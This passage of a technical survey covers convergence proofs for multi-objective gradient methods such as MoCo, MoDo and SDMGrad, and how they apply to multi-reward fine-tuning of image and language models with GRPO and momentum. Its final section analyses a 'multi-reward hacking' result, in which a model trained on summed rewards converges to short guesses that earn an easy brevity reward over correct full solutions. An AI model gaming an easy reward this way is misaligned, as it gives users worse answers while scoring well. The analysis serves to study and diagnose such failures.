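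Without convexity, a single flat reward is enough to make a point stationary, because $d$ is never longer than the shortest individual gradient. Suppose an image generator satisfies a yes-or-no reward once in 10,000 images. The true gradient of that reward is proportional to the success rate, so both it and $d$ are tiny. By this measure the model has almost converged before training starts, even if the other four rewards could still improve a great deal.

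The user doesn't choose the end point either. For example, with one parameter $x$ and two rewards, $-(x+1)^2$ and $-(x-1)^2$, every $x$ between −1 and 1 is Pareto-stationary because the two gradients have opposite signs there. Starting from $x=-3$, the minimum-norm rule moves right and stops at −1, where the first reward is at its maximum of 0 and the second is −4. Starting from 3, it stops at 1, where the rewards are swapped. Equal fixed weights lead to $x=0$ from either start, where both rewards are −1. Fernando and colleagues list the lack of control over the end point as a limitation of MoCo.

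Fixed weights also reach Pareto-stationary points. Chayti, Mirrokni and Jaggi (2026) point out in *Geometry-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization* that wherever a fixed weighted sum stops improving, the average of the objectives' gradients under those weights is zero. Adaptive weights may have one advantage where part of the Pareto front is non-convex. Chen, Lin and colleagues explain that minimising a weighted sum finds only the end points of such a stretch and misses the compromises between them.

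### Growing batches instead of smoothing

Liu and Vicente analysed the minimum-norm rule without smoothing. The solver's direction is then biased, and their proof controls the bias by assuming that the expected error of each gradient estimate is at most proportional to the step size. Because the step size has to shrink during training, the error has to shrink too.

One suggested way to make the gradient error fall as fast as the step size is to use larger batches. The error falls as one over the square root of the batch size, so if the step size falls as $1/\sqrt t$, the batch must grow in proportion to the step number $t$. By step 500 the batch is 500 times as large as at the start, and a 500-step run uses about 250 times as many samples as it would if the batch stayed at its starting size. If the step size falls as $1/t$, the batch must grow as $t^2$.

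The convergence rates are the same as for a single loss: $1/\sqrt t$ for convex losses and $1/t$ for strongly convex ones, which curve upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. These rates describe a gap in the weighted loss, not the length of $d$. The proof doesn't cover non-convex losses. It also assumes that the coefficients change at most in proportion to the change in the gradients, which fails when two gradients nearly coincide and the coefficients jump.

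The gap is hard to interpret because it compares the loss under the coefficients used at each step with the loss of an optimal point under an average of those coefficients. Liu and Vicente acknowledge that this difference need not be positive, because nobody knows in advance which weighted loss the method will end up minimising. To prove that the parameters approach one particular Pareto-optimal point, they also assume that the current coefficients already act much like the final ones.

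### MoCo: averaging the gradients

Fernando and colleagues removed the growing batch and the convexity. MoCo keeps a running average of each reward's gradient, and a batch of constant size is enough. Their proof assumes that every reward has gradients of limited length and limited curvature, that the estimates have limited variance, and that any bias in the individual estimates is small on average. They prove three bounds under increasingly strong conditions:

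| Conditions added | Bound on the average of $\|d\|^2$ shrinks as | Steps needed to halve it | Decay at 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $T^{-1/12}$ | 4,096 times as many | 0.99 |
| Reward values stay bounded | $T^{-2/5}$ | 5.7 times as many | 0.975 |
| Reward values stay bounded, stricter limit on gradient bias | $T^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as many | 0.99 |

The last column sets all unknown constants to one, so it is only a rough guide. Halving the length of $d$, rather than its square, takes almost 17 million times as many steps under the general bound and 16 times as many under the fastest one.

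The proof of the general bound has three steps, and the slow rate comes from the last two.

**The tracked gradients approach the true ones.** Let $y_k$ be the running average for reward $k$, $\beta$ the tracking step (one minus the decay) and $\eta$ the step size for the parameters. Leaving out constants and the bias of the individual estimates, the average squared error satisfies

$$\frac1T\sum_t \mathbb{E}\,\|y_k - g_k\|^2 \;\lesssim\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{\beta T}}_{\text{poor start}} + \underbrace{\beta}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{\eta^2}{\beta^2}}_{\text{lag}}$$

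These terms match the earlier arithmetic for moving averages. An average with tracking step $\beta$ keeps a share of the noise variance proportional to $\beta$ and lags by about $1/\beta$ steps. The parameters move a distance proportional to $\eta$ in each of those steps, so the gradient has moved by about $\eta/\beta$. With $\beta = T^{-1/2}$ and $\eta = T^{-3/4}$, all three terms shrink as $T^{-1/2}$. A fixed decay would leave the noise term at a constant level however long the run, so the theorem needs a decay that gets closer to one for longer runs. (The theorem in the main text of the paper prints $\eta = T^{-1/4}$, but the proof uses $T^{-3/4}$, and only that value gives the stated rate.)

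**The coefficients approach the solution of a regularised problem.** MoCo's penalty on uneven coefficients, with strength $\kappa$, prevents the jumps described earlier. The distance the solution moves is at most proportional to the distance the parameters move divided by $\kappa$, so a larger $\kappa$ makes the solution easier to follow. But the penalty also makes the solution slightly wrong, and the squared length of the direction it gives can be up to $\kappa/2$ above the minimum. Fernando and colleagues shrink $\kappa$ as $T^{-1/6}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. The bound on the squared distance between MoCo's update direction and the true $d$ then shrinks at the same rate. This proves that the noisy solver's bias eventually disappears, although halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps.

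**Every reward rises.** For exact gradients, a step along $d$ raises each reward at a rate of at least $\|d\|^2$. A step along MoCo's direction achieves this rate minus an amount proportional to the distance between the two directions. Rewards cannot rise for ever, so adding up all the steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_t\mathbb{E}\,\|d\|^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\eta T} + \text{average distance from } d + \eta$$

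The distance appears here unsquared. Its square shrinks as $T^{-1/6}$, so the distance shrinks as $T^{-1/12}$, which gives the exponent in the general bound.

### Faster rates from slow coefficients

The proof of the faster MoCo bounds omits the penalty and the second step. It tracks the weighted sum of rewards under the method's current coefficients instead of tracking the true coefficients.

Improving a weighted sum of rewards at every step may not improve the rewards themselves if the coefficients keep changing. For example, if the coefficients alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each step raises the favoured reward while lowering the other by the same amount, every step improves the current weighted sum but neither reward changes over two steps. If reward values have a fixed limit, a change in the coefficients shifts the weighted sum by at most that limit times the size of the change,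 so small changes have little effect. The faster convergence bounds therefore require bounded reward values.

For the $T^{-2/5}$ bound, Fernando and colleagues set the step size of the coefficients to $1/T$, so the total distance the coefficients can travel has a fixed limit, however long the run. The proof bounds the gradient of the weighted sum under the current coefficients, and $d$ is never longer than that gradient. Ordinary training with fixed weights converges in the same way, so the faster theorem doesn't show that MoCo finds the minimum-norm direction during training. The slower general theorem does show this.

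CR-MOGM, Zhou and colleagues' rule for averaging the coefficients, relies on the same kind of control, because its rising decay limits the total change in the coefficients. Xiao and colleagues list its conditions as a constant batch size and bounded reward values, and do not require convexity. They report that it needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples to reach an average $\|d\|^2$ of $\epsilon$, which corresponds to a rate of $T^{-1/2}$. Yang and colleagues give a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ for the same method, which is consistent if their rate refers to $\|d\|$ rather than $\|d\|^2$.

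### Independent batches instead of averaged gradients

A different way to remove the solver's bias is to change how the method estimates inner products. Chen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning*, call their version MoDo. It computes the reward gradients on two independent batches, giving matrices $G_1$ and $G_2$ with one column per reward, and updates the coefficients by

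$$\alpha \leftarrow \Pi_\Delta\big(\alpha - \gamma\,(G_1^{\top}G_2 + \kappa I)\,\alpha\big)$$

where $\Pi_\Delta$ again restores non-negative coefficients that sum to one. In the earlier example, two opposed gradients had true lengths of 1 and 2, and each estimate had a variance of 100. Using one batch for both factors gives average squared lengths of 101 and 104, which look nearly equal. With two batches the averages are the correct 1 and 4. Each individual product is still very noisy, but the small step size $\gamma$ averages the noise out over many steps. MoDo therefore needs no running average of the gradients, but its coefficients are still a kind of running average.

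For losses with limited gradients and curvature, Chen, Fernando and colleagues prove

$$\frac1T\sum_t\mathbb{E}\,\|d\|^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\eta T} + \eta + \gamma + \kappa$$

With $\eta$ and $\gamma$ both at $T^{-1/2}$ and $\kappa$ no larger, the bound shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$, without MoCo's assumption that reward values stay bounded. Setting $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ to zero, which gives training with fixed coefficients, makes the bound smaller, so adapting the coefficients can only weaken this guarantee.

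The benefit of moving the coefficients has to be judged another way, so Chen, Fernando and colleagues also measure the distance between a method's average update direction and the true minimum-norm direction, which they call the conflict-avoidant direction. Xiao and colleagues use the same measure for their method, SDMGrad, which updates the coefficients $S$ times with independent batches before each parameter step. The bound on the distance falls roughly as $S^{-1/4}$, so guaranteeing a small distance requires many updates. Their theorem for $T$ parameter steps uses on the order of $T^2$ coefficient updates per step. Ignoring constants, a target of 0.1 for both the distance and the average $\|d\|^2$ takes 100 parameter steps with 10,000 coefficient updates each, or about a million samples per reward.

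Xiao and colleagues use a single sample instead of the full scheme in their robot-control experiments, because a second sample would mean going through each episode twice. Those experiments therefore don't test the property that the proof depends on.

SDMGrad also lets the user partly influence where it converges. Its direction is $\sum_k\alpha_k g_k + \lambda g_0$, where $g_0$ is the gradient of a weighted sum that the user chooses. With $\lambda = 0$ this is the minimum-norm rule. If $\lambda$ grows as $\sqrt T$, the method provably approaches a point where the chosen sum stops improving, but the bound on the distance between its direction and the conflict-avoidant direction no longer shrinks.

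Yang and colleagues' mirror-descent method uses one gradient sample per inner iteration, while SDMGrad needs two. They prove a convergence rate of $T^{-1/2}$ with a fixed step size for the parameters. With a step size that shrinks during training, they prove a rate of only $1/\ln(T+1)$, so it would take about a million steps to halve the bound reached at 1,000 steps.

### Momentum on the combined gradient

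Momentum on the combined gradient cannot remove a bias that the solver has already introduced. Chayti and colleagues still prove convergence for a method that keeps one running average of the combined gradient, because its coefficients are not computed by solving a problem on the current batch.

The method fixes the coefficients before the batch arrives, so its estimate of the combined gradient is correct on average for those coefficients. It adds the estimate to the running average and moves the parameters a fixed distance along the previous value of that average. It then multiplies each coefficient by an exponential factor that is larger for rewards the step would harm, and rescales the coefficients to sum to one.

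The theorem bounds the average length of the combined gradient, not its square, and the bound shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ steps. This corresponds to $T^{-1/2}$ for the squared length, the same as the other fast rates. The running average uses a decay of $1 - T^{-1/2}$, which is 0.99 for 10,000 steps. The theorem assumes bounded curvature, bounded variance, rewards with an upper limit, and gradients whose length stays bounded throughout the run. Chayti and colleagues can prove the bound on gradient length for exact gradients but have to assume it for noisy ones.

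Keeping one average also helps when there are many rewards. A weighted average of noisy gradients has no more variance than the noisiest of them, so the leading term of the bound doesn't depend explicitly on the number of rewards. Tracking each reward separately introduces a factor of the square root of that number, about 2.2 for five rewards. The leading term can still depend on the size of the network. The proof covers different ways of measuring step length, and for steps that use only the sign of each gradient entry, the constant includes the square root of the number of parameters, or 1,000 for a million.

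Their experiments suggest that this average matters. On MultiMNIST, where a network reads two overlapping digits, the full method reached 90.5% accuracy over three seeds, compared with 81.7% without momentum. Chayti and colleagues did not retune the other settings for each variant, so this gap may exaggerate the effect of momentum. Averaging each task's gradient separately gave 90.2%, practically the same as the full method, as one might expect with only two tasks.

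They also reran MoCo on Cityscapes, where it scored 43% worse than separate networks for each task, compared with the 9.9% drop that Fernando and colleagues had reported. The rerun used a single seed, but the gap is wide enough to show that the convergence rate is a poor guide to how well an implementation will do.

### Comparing the guarantees

Xiao and colleagues compare the methods by how many samples each needs to bring the average $\|d\|^2$ down to $\epsilon$. The last column gives the number needed to also bring the average direction within about $\epsilon$ of the conflict-avoidant one.

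| Method | How it deals with noise | Special conditions | Samples for stationarity | Samples for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMG (Liu and Vicente) | growing batches | convex losses | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | no result |
| CR-MOGM (Zhou and colleagues) | averaged coefficients | bounded reward values | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | no result |
| MoCo | averaged reward gradients | bounded reward values for $\epsilon^{-2}$ only | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-10}$ |
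| MoDo | two independent batches | none | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-8}$ |
| SDMGrad | independent batches, repeated coefficient updates | none | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-6}$ |

The MoCo figure of $\epsilon^{-10}$ differs from the $\epsilon^{-12}$ that follows from the $T^{-1/12}$ bound, and Fernando and colleagues also list $\epsilon^{-12}$. With either figure, MoCo requires the most samples of any entry. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the number of samples by 4 for stationarity alone. If the direction must also be right, it multiplies the number by 64 for SDMGrad and by 1,024 or 4,096 for MoCo.

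Averaging has no advantage over independent batches in this table. MoDo and SDMGrad match the best rate for stationarity under weaker conditions, and they need fewer samples when the direction matters. However, the entries are upper bounds from particular proofs, so a better proof for MoCo could lower its entry without any change to the method.

### The three-way trade-off

In earlier experiments, weights chosen from the gradients often did no better than fixed weights. To explain this, Chen, Fernando and colleagues studied the optimisation error on the training data, the extra error on new data (the generalisation error), and the distance from the conflict-avoidant direction. The coefficient step size $\gamma$ affects all three.

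The update stays close to the conflict-avoidant direction only if the coefficients adapt faster than the parameters move. The bound on the squared distance from that direction contains the terms $\sqrt{\eta/\gamma}$ and $\gamma$, so $\gamma$ has to be small but much larger than $\eta$. The step sizes that gave the best optimisation rate, $\eta = \gamma = T^{-1/2}$, keep the first term constant. With $\eta = T^{-3/4}$ and $\gamma = T^{-1/4}$, the squared distance shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, but the optimisation bound also shrinks only as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving that bound takes 16 times as many steps instead of 4.

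The generalisation error depends on how much the result changes when one of the $n$ training examples is replaced. For non-convex losses, the bound on this error grows as $\sqrt{T/n}$, so longer training improves the fit but raises the bound. With the best balance between these effects, the total error on new data shrinks as $n^{-1/6}$, and halving it takes 64 times as much data. If the method must also approach the conflict-avoidant direction, the rate drops to $n^{-1/10}$, and halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data.

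For strongly convex losses, the gap is even wider. Fixed weights reach $n^{-1/2}$, so four times the data halves the bound. MoDo matches this only if $\gamma$ is at most about $1/T$, which is too small for its coefficients to follow the conflict-avoidant direction. With a larger $\gamma$, the guarantee falls back to $n^{-1/6}$.

A version of the two-parameter toy problem used to test MoCo illustrates the conflict. Fixed weights again got stuck from some starting points. The minimum-norm rule avoided this, but its solution could do worse on new data than the point where fixed weights got stuck. With a carefully tuned $\gamma$, MoDo reached a point that did well on both the training objectives and new data.

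These results explain how adaptive weights could do worse than fixed ones, but they don't prove that they must. Chen, Fernando and colleagues show that their estimate of the sensitivity to one example is tight in the non-convex case, since some problems reach it. For the optimisation error and the distance they prove only upper limits, so a better analysis might find step sizes that do well on both. They also prove that fixed weights stay far from the correct coefficients, but only for the worst fixed weights, which put everything on the reward that should count least. The proof doesn't cover equal weights.

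### Average distance or distance at every step

Chayti and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the average distance. Since $d$ is never longer than the combined gradient, the triangle inequality implies that the distance between them is at most twice the combined gradient's length. Once training has made the combined gradient short, the distance must therefore be small, even with fixed weights. A shrinking average distance is thus not evidence that the coefficients have adapted.

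The same inequality applies to MoCo's faster theorems. The proof of the $T^{-2/5}$ bound shows that the gradient combined with the coefficients in use gets shorter, so its average distance from $d$ must shrink too, although Xiao and colleagues don't state a result for that distance. If the same is true of MoDo's combined gradient, the conflict between optimisation and average distance comes partly from how Chen, Fernando and colleagues bounded the distance.

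SDMGrad limits the distance between its average update direction and the conflict-avoiding direction at every step, which is the kind of guarantee required to protect a reward partway through training. Keeping that limit at every step is why the method requires so many coefficient updates. The average is over repeated draws of the batch, so a single noisy step can still lower a reward.

For exact gradients, Chayti and colleagues prove that after an initial period, the length of the combined gradient stays within $\epsilon$ of the minimum possible. Their bound on the number of steps needed to also reach a Pareto-stationary point grows as $\epsilon^{-13}$, or $10^{13}$ steps for $\epsilon = 0.1$ before constants. They do not claim that this rate is competitive. They also warn that a nearly minimal length does not by itself ensure that every reward improves. If the optimiser uses only the signs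 of the gradient entries, a step can harm one of the rewards even when the length is exactly minimal.

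## Do those theorems cover the fine-tuning of a generative model?

None of them covers a run like MARBLE's from start to finish. The proofs describe plain gradient steps on fixed objectives, with averages that cover more steps as training goes on. Practitioners use a fixed decay, an adaptive optimiser and advantages recomputed from a changing model. A different schedule would close some of these gaps, but others change where training can converge or which rewards it protects along the way.

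| The theorems assume | In practice | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimates are correct on average, or nearly so | GRPO clips its updates and often reuses rollouts; DiffusionNFT approximates the log-probability | One step per batch of rollouts removes the clipping error; the approximation error stays |
| Each average reward is a fixed function of the parameters | Most methods divide by the spread of scores under a changing model | For right-or-wrong rewards, a slightly different objective; for continuous scores, perhaps nothing |
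| The decay approaches one in longer runs | MARBLE keeps it at 0.7 | Raise the decay, or freeze the coefficients late in the run |
| Plain steps, with a smaller learning rate for longer runs | MARBLE uses AdamW at a constant 0.0003 | Lowering the rate is easy; Adam's rescaling can still turn a step against a reward |
| The coefficients fit the gradients they multiply | MARBLE solves for them on unit-length gradients and applies them to unscaled ones | Correct the coefficients for the gradients' lengths |
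| The coefficients change at every step | MARBLE reuses them for nine more steps | With a lower learning rate, they go stale more slowly |

### Clipping and reused rollouts

An inaccurate baseline changes the average of a clipped policy gradient, but not of a plain one. Suppose a rollout is now 1.3 times as likely as when the model generated it, and clipping starts at 1.2. Clipping removes the gradient if the rollout's advantage is +0.1, but keeps it if the advantage is −0.1. Baseline errors of equal size in both directions therefore make the rollout less likely on average.

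*SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for language models that act over several turns. Plain policy gradients with group-relative advantages converge if later rewards count as much as early ones. Clipped updates lose the guarantee of steady improvement if they use the same group mean for every turn, because the expected outcome at a later turn differs from that mean. Trajectory-based image methods have the same structure, with denoising steps in place of turns. Treating the whole output as a single decision restores the guarantee, but dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation breaks it again. According to Hu and colleagues, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch preserves it.

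Clipping has no effect on the first step after sampling, so taking only one step per batch closes this gap but requires more sampling. DiffusionNFT avoids this kind of clipping, but its velocity loss only approximates the log-probability. A convergence proof would need a bound on the approximation error, which Zhao and colleagues do not measure.

### Dividing by a spread that keeps changing

Unlike the group mean, a recomputed standard deviation changes the objective, and how badly depends on the kind of reward.

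For right-or-wrong rewards the change is mild. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, work out the average GRPO update exactly for a small model, and the algebra needs only that answers succeed independently. If a prompt has success rate $p$, the group has $G$ answers and $S$ of them succeed, then the average update before clipping is

$$w_G(p)\,\nabla p, \qquad w_G(p) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\sqrt{S(G-S)}}{G\,p(1-p)}$$

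The multiplier $w_G$ changes the length of the prompt's gradient but not its direction. For a group of 8, it is 1.86 at a success rate of 0.5 and 2.61 at 0.01. Dividing by the true standard deviation would give 2.0 and 10.1, so with a group this small, a prompt with a success rate of 0.01 gets only about a quarter of the weight it would get from the true standard deviation.

Since $w_G$ depends only on $p$, the update is the gradient of some increasing function of $p$. GRPO with fresh rollouts therefore climbs a fixed objective, the average of that function over prompts. The convergence theorems can apply to this objective, but maximising it will trade prompts off differently from maximising the average success rate.

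This repair does not work for continuous scores such as PickScore. If $\mu$ is a prompt's average score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, the update follows $\nabla\mu/\sigma$. This is the gradient of a fixed function only if $\sigma$ depends on the parameters through $\mu$ alone. Two versions of an image generator can have the same average PickScore but different standard deviations, so in general no such function exists. The convergence proofs rely on adding up the gains in a quantity that is bounded above, and there is no such quantity here.

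Ge and colleagues propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that avoids the problem for a single reward by drawing each question with probability proportional to its current standard deviation $\sigma$. The division by $\sigma$ then cancels on average, so the expected update points along the ordinary gradient of the average reward. They prove convergence without assuming that the gradients of different questions are perpendicular. With a 7-billion-parameter model, IS-GRPO still performed slightly better than the other schemes, which were indistinguishable from one another.

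The repair does not extend to MARBLE, because each of its five rewards has its own spread for a given prompt, and one sampling probability cannot cancel five different divisors.

### What a fixed decay leaves behind

Suppose a running average $m_t$ follows a true gradient $g_t$ that moves by at most $\delta$ per step, and each batch estimate has variance $V$. After the start-up period,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|m_t-g_t\|^2 \;\le\; 2\Big[\underbrace{\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}\,V}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\Big(\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\delta\Big)^2}_{\text{lag}}\Big]$$

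The factor of 2 allows for the noise also affecting the path of the parameters. At a decay of 0.7, the bracket is $0.18V + 5.4\delta^2$. A smaller learning rate reduces $\delta$ and therefore the lag term. The noise term stays at $0.18V$ because it contains neither the learning rate nor the number of steps. Both terms go to zero only under a schedule like MoCo's, in which the decay $\rho$ approaches one and the learning rate falls faster than $1-\rho$.

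MARBLE averages coefficients instead of gradients. The same bound applies if $V$ is the variance of a freshly solved set of coefficients and $\delta$ is the change in their average from one refresh to the next. This bounds the distance from the solver's average answer, so a bound on the distance from the correct coefficients must also include the solver's bias.

The theorems for slowly changing coefficients also do not apply, because they require the total change to stay limited and this variation never ends. Suppose each fresh coefficient varies around a stable value with a standard deviation of 0.1. At a decay of 0.7, the smoothed coefficients of five rewards change by a combined 0.13 or so at every refresh. Two refreshes would exceed the total change of about 0.2 that CR-MOGM's schedule allows over all the steps after the hundredth.

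Increasing the decay during training would fix this. So would freezing the coefficients, as Zhao and colleagues did in their final stage, where they are equal. Once the coefficients are frozen, the theory for ordinary training with fixed weights applies.

With plain gradient steps, noise also adds an error term proportional to the learning rate, which never goes away if the rate stays constant. Adam rescales its steps, so noise alone keeps the parameters moving. If noise dominates and the momentum has the default decay of 0.9, a typical step at MARBLE's learning rate is about 0.00007 per parameter, however small the true gradient is.

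Lowering the learning rate towards the end would shrink these steps but would not undo the change of direction that Adam's rescaling causes. Chayti and colleagues prove the closest existing theorem, which covers steps based on the signs of the gradient entries, but their coefficients come from a different rule.

### Coefficients for the wrong lengths

MARBLE's refresh steps and reused steps have different stopping points. In the earlier example of opposed gradients with lengths 1 and 2, coefficients of 2/3 and 1/3 cancel the gradients, so the point counts as converged under the theorems. MARBLE's solver uses only the unit vectors and returns 0.5 and 0.5. On the refresh step, the unit vectors cancel and the model does not move. On the nine reused steps, the program applies the same coefficients to the unscaled gradients, and the model moves along the longer one with a combined gradient of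 length 0.5.

With two opposed rewards, both kinds of step stop only where the gradients have equal length, which is also where training with equal fixed weights would stop. MARBLE therefore no longer stops at every Pareto-stationary point, and the relative sizes of the reward gradients determine the compromise.

One benefit of the change is that MARBLE does not stop when a single reward is flat, because its step length depends on the average length of all the gradients. The theorems' measure counts such a point as convergence.

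Zhao and colleagues explain that measuring the length of every reward's gradient at each step would take as much computation as the full solve. The program could instead reuse the lengths from the last refresh, divide each coefficient by its gradient's length and rescale the results to sum to one. In the example, 0.5 and 0.25 become 2/3 and 1/3, which are the correct coefficients for the unscaled gradients. This needs no extra backward pass. But when the signal-to-noise ratio is low, the measured lengths mostly reflect noise, so the correction would need averaging too.

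Reusing the coefficients for nine steps is a smaller problem for the theory, because the gradients change over ten steps by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate. The error from reuse therefore approaches zero as the learning rate does.

### When momentum helps a language model

The theory closest to current practice leaves out the solver and studies a single reward. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026) wrote *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* to explain reports that momentum brings no consistent benefit in such training. Their setup has one prompt, a finite list of possible answers, a separate parameter for each answer, and a reward of 1 or 0. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ keeps the model near a reference. The update is the natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the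 model's probabilities.

In this model the exact update always points straight at the best parameter setting and shortens as the model approaches it. Momentum mixes in older, longer updates, so the model arrives sooner. Wang and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and at least two steps, raising the decay always gives a better result as long as

$$\rho \le \Big(\frac{1-\eta\lambda}{1+\eta\lambda}\Big)^2$$

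This limit on the decay prevents overshooting, and it is 0.67 when $\eta\lambda = 0.1$. Ten steps without momentum leave 35% of the distance to the optimum, and ten steps with a decay of 0.5 leave 31%. Raising the learning rate by about 10% would have about the same effect without momentum, so the theorem alone does not strongly support smoothing.

Sampling noise makes the comparison harder. Wang and colleagues hold the learning rate times the number of steps constant and let the learning rate shrink. For a batch of $B$ answers, the difference between two independent runs, one with momentum and one without, has a standard deviation of order $\sqrt{\eta/B}$, whatever the decay. The expected gain depends on how the decay changes:

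| | Decay fixed at 0.9 | Decay rising so that $\eta/(1-\rho)$ stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from momentum | shrinks in proportion to $\eta$ | approaches a positive constant |
| Standard deviation of the difference | shrinks as $\sqrt\eta$ | shrinks as $\sqrt\eta$ |
| Chance of beating a run without momentum | approaches 1/2 | approaches 1 |
| Simulated gain divided by its standard deviation, at $\eta = 1/4096$ | 0.045 | 3.8 |

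The last row comes from simulations with ten possible answers, three of them correct, and 50,000 runs per setting. If the differences are roughly normal, a ratio of 0.045 means momentum does better about 52% of the time. The right-hand column applies only when $\eta/(1-\rho)$ is at most $1/(4\lambda)$.

A further theorem compares two ways of reaching the same point. A smaller learning rate with a higher decay can match the exact-gradient result of a larger rate with a lower decay, and the final scores then vary less between runs. In the limit of long training with small steps, the variance ratio is

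$$\frac{1+\sqrt{1-4\lambda h_2}}{1+\sqrt{1-4\lambda h_1}}$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the values of $\eta/(1-\rho)$ in the lower-decay and higher-decay runs. The ratio cannot fall below one half, so momentum can at best remove half of the variance between runs.

The rule of Wang and colleagues and MoCo's schedule both raise the decay as the learning rate falls. In terms of the noise-and-lag bound, both remove the noise. MoCo's schedule also removes the lag, while the other rule keeps it constant because old gradients are useful in Wang and colleagues' model. They are useful there because, with one prompt and one reward, an old gradient can be too long but never points the wrong way. Multi-reward training violates this assumption, since the combined direction turns as the rewards' gradients and coefficients change.

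Experiments with real language models support the advice to raise the momentum decay. Wang and colleagues used GRPO with three seeds per setting. On Qwen3-4B-Base, decays far above 0.9 improved accuracy on held-out mathematics problems, both with plain gradient steps and with AdamW. Halving the learning rate and raising the decay kept the low spread of the smaller rate and scored slightly better than the larger rate with a decay of 0.9. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy after 150 steps was 44.2% without momentum, 44.3% with a decay of 0.9 and 46.1% with a decay of $1-10^{-9}$.

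That last decay is so close to one that, over 150 steps, the optimiser effectively takes a plain average of every gradient since the start. By the end of the run, the gradients in that average are about 75 steps old on average. They still did more good than harm, so the reward gradient must have kept a fairly stable direction in these runs. The decay is also far beyond the theory's limit for plain steps, so the 32-billion-parameter result supports the general advice more than the formula. These results don't test averaged coefficients, because a single reward needs none.

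### GRPO with several rewards added together

Adams, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM*, prove a convergence theorem for models that handle images and text and can call external tools. (LVLM stands for large vision-language model.) Training adds $K$ rewards, such as correct format and correct answer, into one score and runs GRPO on it. The theorem has no solver and no smoothing, so it corresponds to fixed weights. For $T$ steps with groups of $G$ answers, it states

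$$\frac1T\sum_t\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J\|^2 \le \underbrace{\frac{2L\,(J^*-J_0)}{\sqrt T}}_{\text{distance to go}} + \underbrace{\frac{L\,(\sigma_b^2+K\sigma_c^2)}{G\sqrt T}}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{2\lambda R_{\max}^2}{\sqrt T}}_{\text{penalty}}$$

Here $J$ is the summed reward minus the penalty for leaving the original model, and $J_0$ and $J^*$ are its starting and best values. $L$ is an upper bound on the curvature of $J$, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The noise has a base variance $\sigma_b^2$ and a further $\sigma_c^2$ for each reward.

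All three terms vanish as $T$ grows, but only because the theorem sets the learning rate to $1/(L\sqrt T)$. At a fixed rate $\eta$, the first term falls as $1/T$, but the noise term becomes $L\eta(\sigma_b^2+K\sigma_c^2)/G$, a floor that does not shrink with training. More rewards raise this floor and larger groups lower it. The variances measured in the paper's simulations grow almost linearly with the number of rewards. If that trend continues to five rewards, groups would have to be about 4.5 times as large as with one reward to keep the same floor.

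The third term is puzzling because the penalty is already part of $J$, so the standard argument for gradient ascent does not produce a separate term for it. The proof adds the term in its last step without deriving it. Adams and colleagues also describe the penalty as raising the level at which convergence stops, but their printed term shrinks to zero.

The theorem also assumes that GRPO's estimates are correct on average and that their variance depends on $K$ and $G$ in this way. In the appendix, the bound on the variance of the summed score grows as $K^2$ instead of $K$. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then gives the advantages a variance of one, whatever the number of rewards. Larger groups also can't remove the noise that comes from the choice of prompts, as the exact error formula for simplified GRPO showed earlier. The theorem mentions a clipping limit, but the proof never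 uses it.

The simulations agree with the theorem only in that larger groups took fewer steps. According to its corollary, groups 16 times as large should cut the number of steps by a factor of 256 and the total number of samples by a factor of 16. When Adams and colleagues went from groups of 4 to groups of 64, the number of steps fell 7-fold and the number of samples more than doubled.

The reported numbers also conflict. With two rewards and groups of 16, the gradient's length takes 11,560 steps to fall to 0.01 in one comparison and 8,420 in another, yet its length after 10,000 steps is 0.0121 in both. Training with more rewards is probably noisier, but this paper does not establish by how much.

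### An unwanted answer without any noise

At best, smoothing brings an estimate closer to the true gradient, but Li and colleagues prove that following the true gradient of a summed reward can still lead to an unwanted answer.

Their example has one prompt and two yes-or-no rewards, a main one such as correctness and an easier one such as brevity. The model chooses among three kinds of answer. With the settings that Li and colleagues use for their illustration, the average rewards are:

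| Answer | Correct | Brief | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short guess | 0.10 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Full solution | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

Two numbers generate this table. The compatibility $c = 0.1$ is the chance that an answer of either useful kind earns both rewards. The success rate $s = 0.9$ is the chance that a full solution is correct when it does not earn both. For the plain sum, the short guess leads by

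$$(1-c)(1-s) = 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$$

This lead is positive whenever both numbers are below one. The guess wins because brevity is certain and correctness is not.

The theorem covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike, scores one success above none, and scores two successes at least as high as one. It requires $c$ and $s$ below one, groups of at least two answers, and a positive step size. Under the average update, with all randomness removed, the probability of the short guess then approaches one from any finite starting point. The proof covers GRPO with and without division by the standard deviation, and the exact policy gradient.

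Starting from probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45, the exact calculation first favours the full solution, but the guess later overtakes it. This can take far more steps than any fine-tuning run has. With $c = 0.8$ and $s = 0.5$, it took about a million steps from one starting point.

Whether the result counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted. If only correctness matters, it is a failure whenever $s > 0$. If the designer values correctness at $w_P$ and brevity at $w_A$, it is a failure when $s\,w_P > w_A$. With $w_P = 0.9$ and $w_A = 0.1$, the guess is worth 0.19 and the full solution 0.83.

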